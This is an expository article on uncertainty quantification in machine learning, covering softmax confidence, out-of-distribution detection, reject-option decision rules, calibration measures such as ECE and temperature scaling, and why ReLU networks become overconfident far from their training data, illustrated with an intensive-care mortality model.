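# Uncertainty quantification for the safe use of machine learning: calibration, out-of-distribution detection and overconfidence

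## What a model's uncertainty is and why safe use depends on it

Uncertainty quantification is the study of how far a machine learning model's output can be trusted. A classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed set of classes, even when it is probably wrong. If each answer comes with a sound estimate of its reliability, operators can let the system act on the more reliable answers and send the rest to a person. This arrangement fails when the estimates are wrong. Confidence can exceed accuracy on inputs similar to the training data (in-distribution overconfidence). It can also stay high or rise as inputs become less like the training data (out-of-distribution overconfidence), and a correction that works on familiar inputs may not help there.

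A survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, separates the methods that produce predictions, such as training several networks instead of one, from the measures that condense those predictions into an uncertainty score. It treats calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right, as a related but separate topic. At decision time, out-of-distribution detection uses the score to flag inputs from outside the training distribution, and selective prediction uses it to abstain on doubtful cases.

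### From a patient's record to a confidence

In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) studied a neural network that predicts death in intensive care. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-IV, a database from one hospital in Boston. Its input is 48 hours of data on 16 variables, including blood pressure, creatinine, age and a bedside score of consciousness.

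A layer of 100 units processes the hours in order and passes its results to a layer of 20 units, which feeds a layer of 10. Each unit outputs one number for each patient, called its activation. The layer of 10 is the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Its activations serve as the patient's features and contain whatever the network has extracted from the record. The final layer forms two weighted sums of them, one for survival and one for death. These raw scores are the logits. If h is the list of ten activations, the logits are z = Wh + b, where training has set the weights W and the offsets b.

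The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a model gives a patient logits of 2.0 for survival and −1.5 for death. The exponentials are about 7.39 and 0.22, so the softmax probability of survival is 7.39 / 7.61, or 0.97. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) defines confidence as the highest softmax probability, which is 0.97 here.

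The softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so anything that widens the gap pushes confidence towards 1. Doubling both logits in the example gives 0.999. The probabilities also always add to 1 over the known classes, so the softmax can't assign any probability to the record being unlike anything in the training data.

Pardo and colleagues tested the Boston network, unchanged, on records from other hospitals. They paired patients who died with patients who survived and counted how often the network gave the higher risk to the one who died. It did so in 83.4% of pairs from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, and in 86.8% of pairs from Bern. In Amsterdam the figure was 48.9%, about chance. The Boston figure was 94.2%, but it was inflated because most of those test patients had also been in the training data. Retraining on local records raised the Amsterdam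 figure to 97.4%, so those records did contain the information the network needed. All these figures cover only the last 48 hours of a stay, when the outcome is near, so they don't show that the network can give early warning.

Amsterdam is an extreme case. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, death-prediction models lost between 6.45 and 11.5 points on the same scale when moved from one hospital's data to MIMIC-IV. But Amsterdam shows the difficulty well, because the softmax still returned two probabilities for every patient there, in the same form as those it had produced in Boston.

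### Three questions behind one number

A doctor who sees the prediction "survival, 0.97" might want to know whether it is right, whether the case is ambiguous (patients with exactly this record sometimes live and sometimes die), or whether the patient is unlike those in the training data.

A model's confidence can differ from how well its training data support the prediction. A patient with an even chance of survival should get a confidence near 0.5, and this low confidence is correct even if the training data include many patients with the same condition. A patient with a disease absent from the training data may get 0.97 because a few readings happen to resemble those of past survivors. Even if that patient survives, there was no good reason to rely on the prediction.

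In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish "label uncertainty", which is doubt about which known label is correct, from "OOD uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the input belongs to the training distribution. Their standard example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

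Research on models that can decline to answer makes much the same distinction. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. They explain that an ordinary classifier supports only ambiguity rejection because it learns the relation between inputs and labels, P(Y|X), but usually learns nothing about how common an input is, P(X). In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) attribute ambiguity to overlapping classes and mislabelled training examples, and novelty to rarity or a shift between training and deployment. These causes cannot be told apart from a low softmax confidence, and an input can be novel even when the confidence is high.

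### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A second pair of terms classifies uncertainty by whether more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting data from more patients of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Someone who knew the exact probability of death for every possible record would have no epistemic uncertainty, but still could not predict which of two patients with identical records would die.

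The usual way to measure the two parts requires several models. In the standard formula, given by Gillis and Trappenberg, total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. Entropy measures spread, and is 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0 for a certain outcome. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and the epistemic part is the total minus the aleatoric part.

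If two models both give a patient a 0.5 probability of death, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one model gives a second patient a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, the average and the total are the same as before, but each model's own entropy is zero, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these patients apart, although collecting more data would be worthwhile for the second.

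The division is not sharp. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can lower the aleatoric part. The Amsterdam records, for example, lacked an index of chronic illness that the Boston network used, so any difference in survival that chronic illness causes looks like noise. A model given the index could learn that difference. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore call the split a modelling convention and not a property of the data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a case that fits neither label well, in which a model that can only draw straight boundaries is applied to a problem whose true boundary is curved. The errors come from a wrong model, yet more data will not remove them.

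Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" should refer to. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), the machine-learning literature uses each term for several incompatible quantities. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, gives the example of a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of the opposite answer, like the two disagreeing models above. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still possible, since only two remain. The terms are still useful for saying what kind of remedy might work, but a number labelled "epistemic" means little without the formula used to calculate it.

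### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Strictly, these terms describe where an input came from, not how unusual it looks. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection for this reason. If a model is trained on patients from the Boston hospital, a very unusual patient from that hospital is an outlier but still ID, while a patient from Amsterdam with unremarkable readings is OOD.

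Researchers distinguish two main kinds of change. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label does not, as when a cartoon of a cat replaces a photograph of the same cat. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to none of the training classes, as when a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane. Every available label is then wrong, so the model should decline to answer.

Authors differ on which of these a detector should catch. *COOkeD* (2025) follows a common convention in image recognition and counts only semantic shift as OOD, because a good classifier should be able to handle a cartoon cat. That convention makes little sense in intensive care. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) note that when a model's classes are "dies" and "survives", a third class is very unlikely to appear. They count a patient as OOD whenever the distribution of inputs has changed,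 even if the link between readings and outcome has changed too. Stricter definitions of covariate shift require that link to stay fixed. Their test cases include newborns presented to a model trained on adults, patients from another database, and records in which one value has been multiplied by 10 or more. Another study of patient records, *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data* (2020), adds a change in hospital organisation that alters the mix of emergency and planned admissions.

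The same flagged input can therefore count as a success in one paper on "OOD detection" and a false alarm in another. Simple safeguards also catch only some OOD inputs. Pardo and colleagues clip each reading to a fixed clinical range (mean blood pressure to between 10 and 150 mmHg, for instance), which stops a typing error from reaching the network as a huge number but doesn't catch an unfamiliar combination of individually plausible values.

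### When to act and when to refer

Suppose that a wrong automatic decision costs C, that referral to a person costs R, and that a correct decision costs nothing. If the prediction is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)C on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than referral when (1 − p)C < R, which rearranges to

p > 1 − R/C

With C = 100 and R = 5, the system should act only when its highest class probability is above 0.95. The rule comes from C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states it for any table of losses. The system should predict when the smallest expected loss is below the loss from rejecting, and reject otherwise. With two classes, the rule rejects cases only if R is less than half of C, because the higher of the two probabilities is never below 0.5.

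The p in this rule is the true probability of being right, but a deployed system has only its confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues stress that Chow's rule is optimal only if the two are the same. Suppose the model gives a group of cases a confidence of 0.97. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so the system acts, at an expected cost of 3 per case. If the model is right on only 85% of them, the actual cost averages 15 per case, while referral would have cost 5. Underconfidence does less harm in this example. A model that gives 0.90 but is right 97% of the time refers cases at a cost of 5 each when it could have handled them for 3.

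The threshold works as intended only if the model is calibrated. The next section covers how to measure calibration, usually by the expected calibration error, and how to improve it with methods such as temperature scaling. Calibration alone does not make a model useful, though. In the eICU data that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used, 6.77% of patients died in hospital. A model that predicted "survives" for every patient with a confidence of 0.932 would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would not help a doctor distinguish one patient's risk from another's.

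The intensive-care network, by contrast, ranks patients well but gives inaccurate probabilities of death. Even after local retraining, these were too bunched together and systematically shifted. The bedside display applies fixed thresholds to them to sort patients into four states, one of which is "dead within 48 hours". Between 54% and 85% of patients who died, depending on the database, never settled into that state. Yet the network picked out 89% to 95% of deaths in the final window when the threshold was chosen on the test data, which somewhat inflates the result. Pardo and colleagues attribute the missed deaths to the step that converts probabilities into states, but had not yet tested whether recalibration would fix the problem.

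Unfamiliar inputs complicate the rule further. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) works out the best policy when some inputs are OOD, and it depends on two quantities. One is r(x), the expected cost of acting if the input is familiar. The other is g(x), the ratio of how common such an input is among unfamiliar cases to how common it is among familiar ones. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, and acting on an OOD input costs A, the system should act when

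r(x) + (π / (1 − π)) · (A − R) · g(x) ≤ R

Suppose 1% of patients are OOD and A is 50. For a well-calibrated confidence of 0.97, r(x) is 3, and the inequality holds only while g(x) is below about 4.4. A patient whose readings are ten times as common in the unfamiliar group should therefore go to a doctor despite the 0.97 confidence. If π = 0, the extra term vanishes, leaving Chow's rule. Confidence alone is therefore enough only where no unfamiliar patients can arrive, which few hospitals could guarantee. No one knows g(x) in advance either, because it depends on what the unfamiliar patients will look like.

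### Scoring a detector

In practice, a detector replaces g(x) with a novelty score, a number that should be higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, and flags any input whose score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is one minus the confidence. Two measures of how well such a score works are common in the literature, and *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023), a benchmark on patient records, reports both.

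The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. For example, 20 familiar (ID) patients might have scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four unfamiliar (OOD) patients might have scores of 4.5, 16.5, 22 and 25. The unfamiliar patients outscore 4, 16, 20 and 20 familiar ones respectively, which is 60 of the 80 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The percentages for the Boston network above are also AUROCs, but they compare patients who died with patients who survived.

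FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. In the example, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 familiar patients, which puts it just above 19. The unfamiliar patients at 4.5 and 16.5 are also accepted, so FPR95 is 50%.

Neither measure reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one patient in a thousand is OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar patients raises about 50 false alarms per thousand patients and catches at most one real case.

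An AUROC under 50 means that, in most pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, the detector gives the unfamiliar input the lower novelty score. When the score is one minus the confidence, the model assigns higher confidence to the unfamiliar input in those pairs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues multiplied a single variable in eICU records by 1,000 and used softmax confidence to look for the altered records. With one type of network the AUROC was 13.2, so the altered record received the higher confidence in roughly 87 pairs out of 100. Ulmer and colleagues had seen the same pattern four years earlier in most of the models they tested.

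Inverting the score would raise that AUROC from 13.2 to 86.8, but this would not work in general. In the same paper, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 98.3 when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on images from other datasets, and inverting the score would have lowered that to 1.7. Whoever deploys the detector would need to know beforehand which kind of unfamiliar input to expect to decide whether to invert the score.

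## Calibration: matching stated confidence to how often a model is right

Chow's rule for acting or referring relies on calibrated confidence. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define calibration for the top class, meaning the class that the model predicts. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

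P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8, then, 80% should be right.

A model can meet this condition and still be overconfident when it predicts a particular class. Suppose it gives 100 patients a confidence of 0.90, predicting survival for 80 of them and death for 20. If 76 of the 80 survive and 14 of the 20 die, the model is right about 90 of the 100 patients, which matches its confidence, but its predictions of death at that confidence are right only 70% of the time.

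Class-wise calibration rules this out. It turns each class into a separate yes-or-no question, as Thompson and Desai (2026) describe in *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation*. If p_k is the model's probability for class k, the condition is

P(Y = k | p_k = q) = q, for every class k and every q

Full calibration is stricter still, because it looks at the whole list of probabilities at once:

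P(Y = k | p_1, …, p_K) = p_k, for every class k

These conditions are equivalent with two classes but can differ with three. A class-wise check on "cat" groups all images with a cat probability of 0.3, however the model divides the other 0.7 between dog and fox, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Full calibration compares only images with the same three probabilities, and few test sets are large enough for that. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) give the full definition in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* but measure calibration for the top class. Most of the figures below are also for the top class.

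### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so analysts estimate accuracy over ranges of confidence. Guo and colleagues sort predictions into bins of equal width and compute the accuracy and mean confidence in each. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may be based on only a few predictions.

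Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions. With n predictions in total and n_m of them in bin m,

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Take 100 predictions in two bins. In one bin, 60 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80. In the other, 40 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

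The model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, and ECE counts both as error. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the mean confidence is 0.78, the accuracy is 0.74 and the ECE drops to 0.04, although the model is the same, because overconfidence in some predictions cancels underconfidence in others. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide miscalibration in this way, and that sampling error raises the estimate.

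Sampling error matters most when bins contain few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 0.90. It will often get eight or ten right instead of nine, and either result adds to ECE. The average gap is 0.07 with ten predictions in the bin and below 0.01 with 1,000. In Thompson and Desai's simulations, where predictions were calibrated by construction, ECE also fell towards zero as the sample grew from ten thousand to ten million. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of ECE, the bias from sampling error becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions.

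These biases can reverse a finding. Minderer and colleagues compared image classifiers of one design and found a nearly straight-line relation between ECE and error rate, but whether the more accurate models had lower or higher ECE depended on the number of bins. The upward bias from small bins is larger for less accurate models, so changing the bins changes the ranking. The difference between an ECE of 0.03 in one paper and 0.05 in another may therefore reflect only different bins or test sets.

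According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can sometimes lower the expected error on a binned measure by stating different ones, which moves predictions into other bins. The proposed remedy sums the errors in each bin instead of averaging them, then adds up the squares of those sums. Because the variances of independent outcomes add, honest predictions have the same expected score however they are binned, and a forecaster gains nothing by moving them between bins.

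### Proper scoring rules

Calibration, even if measured perfectly, is a poor measure of a model, as the earlier example of predicting the same survival rate for every patient showed. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalArena* that replacing every prediction with the base rate, as in that example, is the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, but it discards everything the classifier had learned about individual cases.

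Proper scoring rules avoid this trap. A scoring rule gives each prediction a loss once the outcome is known, and it is proper if stating the true probabilities minimises the expected loss. Two are standard:

- Log loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the class that turned out to be true.
- The Brier score is Σ_k (y_k − p_k)², where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

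If a two-class classifier is right 80% of the time, its expected Brier score is 0.32 when it states a confidence of 0.8, 0.34 at 0.9, and 0.40 at 1.0. Log loss penalizes certainty much more heavily. Its expected value is 0.50 at 0.8 and 0.54 at 0.9, but infinite at 1.0, because a single wrong answer at full confidence has infinite loss.

Every proper loss splits into calibration error and refinement error. Let c be the class frequencies that actually occur among inputs with the prediction p. For the Brier score the split is

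expected loss = E[Σ_k (p_k − c_k)²] + E[Σ_k c_k(1 − c_k)]

The left-hand term is the calibration error. The right-hand term is the refinement error, and it is small when the predictions separate the classes well. Imagine a ward where half the patients die. Model A gives everyone a 0.5 chance. Model B divides the patients into two equal groups, predicts death at 0.9 for one and survival at 0.9 for the other, and is right 80% of the time in both. The scores are:

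| | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

A is perfectly calibrated and B is not, but any doctor would prefer B.

B's fault is also easy to fix. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) prove that refinement error equals the lowest loss that can be reached by relabelling a model's predictions, for instance by changing every 0.9 to 0.8. Calibration error is the loss that the best relabelling removes. Relabelling could not turn A into B, because A gives every patient the same prediction.

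### Temperature scaling

The most common way to relabel a neural network's predictions is temperature scaling. It changes one number, the temperature T, and leaves the trained weights alone:

1. Set aside labelled examples that played no part in training, and record the network's logits for each.
2. For a candidate T, divide all the logits by T, apply the softmax and compute the average log loss on these examples.
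3. Keep the T with the lowest loss.
4. In use, divide the logits of each new input by that T before the softmax.

Logits of (4, 1, 0) give a confidence of 0.94 at T = 1, which is the ordinary softmax. At T = 2 the logits become (2, 0.5, 0) and the confidence falls to 0.74. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the model's accuracy don't change. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. For Model B, T = 1.58 lowers every confidence of 0.9 to 0.8 and eliminates the calibration error.

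The temperature must be fitted on examples the network was not trained on. A network that has learned its training labels almost perfectly is nearly always right on those examples, so its high confidence there looks justified, and a temperature fitted to them would not correct its overconfidence on new ones.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that the temperature is easy to fit because the loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum, as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. At that minimum, the average log loss equals the loss expected if the model's probabilities were true. If there are no misclassifications, the loss keeps falling as T approaches 0, and every confidence goes to 1. This is a real danger with small samples, since a model with 98% accuracy has a better than even chance of making no errors on 30 examples. Forbidding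 temperatures below 1 is a simple safeguard. The method also works for a model that outputs only probabilities, because their logarithms can replace the logits and give the same result.

Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can't lower some confidences and raise others. In the ECE example above, suppose there are two classes and every prediction has its bin's mean confidence. Lowering 0.90 to 0.80 requires a temperature of 1.58, while raising 0.60 to 0.65 requires one of 0.65. According to Berta and colleagues' paper on early stopping, temperature scaling is exactly right when two classes are equally common and their logits follow bell curves of equal width, placed symmetrically around zero. If one class is rarer, as death is in most hospital data, the correction also needs an added constant.

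Vector scaling and matrix scaling are more flexible versions of temperature scaling. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant, and matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a full matrix. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of this kind that never changes a predicted class.

### Are newer networks worse calibrated?

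A study from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues tested whether this was still true. They used six image datasets and four text-classification tasks, fitted each correction on a held-out validation set and measured ECE with 15 bins. The uncorrected ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

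| Data and network | Uncorrected | Histogram binning | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 1.26 | 25.49 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 4.85 | 6.48 | 2.02 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 1.86 | did not converge |
| Reuters news, averaging network | 0.85 | 1.75 | 0.91 | 1.58 |

CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. LeNet-5 is a five-layer design from the 1990s, and the ResNets are much deeper and more accurate. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Matrix scaling did badly on CIFAR-100 because it had to fit 10,100 parameters from 5,000 validation images. On the Reuters articles, the expected calibration error was already low, and temperature scaling increased it very slightly.

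Guo and colleagues varied the design of their networks. ECE rose with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that these were causes, but they proposed a mechanism in which a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss got worse, because the network's probability estimates were deteriorating even as it chose classes more accurately.

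*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) expresses part of this as an inequality in which test ECE is at most training ECE plus the difference between the two. A network that is right about every training example, with confidence near 1, has a training ECE near zero, so almost all of its test ECE must come from that difference.

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found no general trend toward worse calibration as accuracy improved, contrary to what the 2017 results had suggested. Some of the newest and most accurate designs, including the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. Unlike the ResNets, neither relies on convolutions, which are filters that slide across an image. Within most families, the larger models had a somewhat higher ECE but made fewer errors.

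More pretraining did not explain the difference. For one ResNet-type model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture, though they did not isolate which part of it is responsible. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. This is compatible with the ResNet result, which compared different amounts of pretraining rather than pretraining with none.

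Minderer and colleagues also compared two models that could decline doubtful cases for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 8 points lower, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower overall penalty at every rate of declining up to 70%. This is unsurprising, because the gap in accuracy was much wider than the gap in calibration, but it is still a reason not to choose a model by ECE alone.

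### What recent work has changed

*CalArena* is the largest comparison of corrections so far, covering nearly 2,000 model-dataset pairs. Berta and colleagues rank methods by how much they improve the Brier score, so a method that calibrates a model by discarding information scores worse. They report the share of rival methods that each method beats. On image tasks with more than two classes, the uncorrected models beat fewer than 20% of their rivals, and the best correction beat about 95%. On two-class tabular data with older kinds of model, the uncorrected models beat about 50% and the best correction about 60%, so recalibration hardly mattered. These shares don't show how large the improvements were.

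Structured matrix scaling performed best among the methods for several classes. It has as many parameters as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017, but adds penalties that depend on the number of classes and examples. Plain matrix scaling barely beat temperature scaling. The team that ran the comparison had earlier proposed structured matrix scaling, though they have published the predictions and code for others to check. Methods based on bins ranked well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse, which is a good reason not to judge corrections by ECE.

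Other work varies the temperature from input to input. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) sets it from the gap between the two highest logits. On ImageNet this lowered ECE from 3.65% to 0.52% for a ResNet and from 5.62% to 0.48% for a Vision Transformer. Methods that change the training loss were less dependable in the same comparison. One lowered the ResNet's ECE to 1.35% but raised the transformer's to 6.29%.

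Training losses designed for calibration discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing might replace a target of 1 with 0.975. Entropy regularisation rewards more spread-out predictions, and focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with such losses. None of the losses consistently beat ordinary log loss once they had applied a correction after training. Without that correction, label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks.

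Smaller studies have had similar results. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) studied models that label each part of a scan and found that temperature scaling calibrated them about as well as a purpose-built loss. The loss does have the practical advantage of needing no held-out data, which is useful because medical datasets are often small. In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) dropped the extra losses from their design and reached an ECE of 0.010 on CIFAR-10, against 0.044 to 0.102 for ten other methods. Temperature scaling on its own was one of those ten, so the rest of their network accounts for some of the improvement.

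Developers commonly stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Berta and colleagues show that the two parts of this loss, calibration error and refinement error, usually reach their minimums at different times, so stopping then usually minimises neither. They recommend keeping the version of the network whose held-out loss is lowest after temperature scaling. This reduced the final log loss on three image datasets and on most of the larger tabular datasets they tried, but results on small datasets were noisy. The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues observed late in training is therefore no reason to stop early, because temperature scaling can remove it afterwards.

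Methods for measuring calibration have also improved. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that corrects the predictions and uses it to estimate the calibration error, where ordinary ECE in effect fits a histogram. When the error is measured as the absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, the estimate is unbiased as long as the function correctly identifies which probabilities are too high and which are too low. This is easier than estimating the size of each gap. Thompson and Desai extend ECE beyond the top class. They measure how often the true class is the model's first choice, second choice and so on, then compare the entropy of those frequencies with the entropy of the stated probabilities.

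A harder problem is that the labels may be too simple. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 51 people. If 30 people see a cat and 21 see a dog, the ordinary dataset still records one answer. The study fits a temperature to those single answers, compares the resulting confidence with the full spread of human judgements, and finds that the two still differ. For ambiguous cases, agreement with the recorded label therefore guarantees less than it appears to.

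### An average over one distribution

Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a model can be calibrated for the whole group but overconfident for part of it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.90. It is right about 92% of the 900 patients who are under 80 years old and about 72% of the 100 who are older. Overall it is right about 900 of the 1,000, so it is calibrated at this confidence. If an error counts as a loss of 100 and a referral as a loss of 15, the threshold for acting on a prediction is 0.85, and the system acts on all 1,000. For the older patients, the average loss from acting is 28, almost twice the loss from referral.

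Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it gives patients with the same logits the same confidence whatever their age. The correction would have to use age as well, and someone would have to know to check age.

The same model is no longer calibrated if it is used at a hospital where half the patients are over 80. Its predictions at 0.90 confidence are now right 82% of the time because the mix of patients is different, even though it performs as before within each age group. A temperature fitted at the old hospital does not account for this change.

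Minderer and colleagues found that calibration generally got worse as they corrupted images more heavily, but more slowly for newer architectures. The models that best balanced accuracy and calibration on ordinary images also did so on several unfamiliar datasets. But Ovadia and colleagues had reported in 2019 that improvements from calibration methods often failed to carry over to shifted data. Good calibration on familiar data may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing an architecture but a poor one for choosing a calibration method.

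Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between calibration after a shift and calibration on familiar images in five of their eight tasks, which included changes of scanner, staining method and patient population. For single models, adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out data gave the best calibration after a shift, but sometimes made it noticeably worse on familiar images. A developer who doesn't know how often shifts will occur can't tell whether adding the photographs is better.

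Calibration can't solve the problem under semantic shift, where inputs belong to none of the model's classes. A cat-and-dog classifier is always wrong about aeroplanes, so it would need a confidence of zero to be calibrated on them, but no temperature can bring its confidence below 0.5. With two classes, temperature scaling also keeps inputs in the same order of confidence, so it can't make the aeroplanes easier to pick out.

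## Why classifiers can grow more confident far from their training data

A classifier can become more confident as its inputs become less like its training data. For one large family of neural networks, this follows from how they compute their outputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Later work extended the argument to changes in a single variable and to groups of networks, and found conditions under which confidence stays bounded or falls.

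### Networks made of affine pieces

The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 if it is not. A unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, and such a chain collapses into a single one. Its logits are then

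f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row for each class and one column for each input variable, and a is a list of offsets. A function of this form is called affine. V and a change only when some unit switches on or off.

All inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a polytope, a region with flat sides. Each hidden unit contributes one flat boundary, and the polytope lies on one side of it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so finitely many polytopes cover the input space, and some of them must extend to infinity.

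Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, with activations h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x). Let its logits be z₁ = 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 1 and z₂ = h₁ + h₂ + 3. With a single input, the polytopes are intervals:

| Interval | Units that are on | z₁ | z₂ | Gap z₁ − z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | second | 4 − 3x | 4 − x | −2x |
| x from 0 to 1 | both | 4 − x | 4 | −x |
| x above 1 | first | 2x + 1 | x + 3 | x − 2 |

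Suppose the training data lie between 0 and 3. In that range the predictions are never very confident, since the probability of the first class stays between 0.27 (at x = 1) and 0.73 (at x = 3). Above 3 no unit switches on or off, so the logits continue along the same two lines. At x = 10 they are 21 and 13, which gives the first class a probability of 0.9997. The probability is also 0.9997 at x = −4, on the other side of the data, although no training example supports either prediction.

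The same description fits networks with convolutions, skip connections, and average or max pooling. It also fits "leaky" ReLUs, which shrink negative sums instead of replacing them with 0.

### Why the confidence tends to 1

For inputs with many dimensions, Hein and colleagues take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. Polytopes are convex, so the straight line between any two points of a polytope stays inside it. The input therefore can't leave a polytope and later return. There are only finitely many polytopes, so from some α onwards the input stays in one of them.

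Inside that last polytope the logits are affine, and the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k is the row of V for class k. Let k be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its gap over every other class grows in a straight line as α increases, while the offsets stay the same. The softmax probability of class k is

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−gap over class j))

Every term in the sum shrinks towards 0, so the probability tends to 1.

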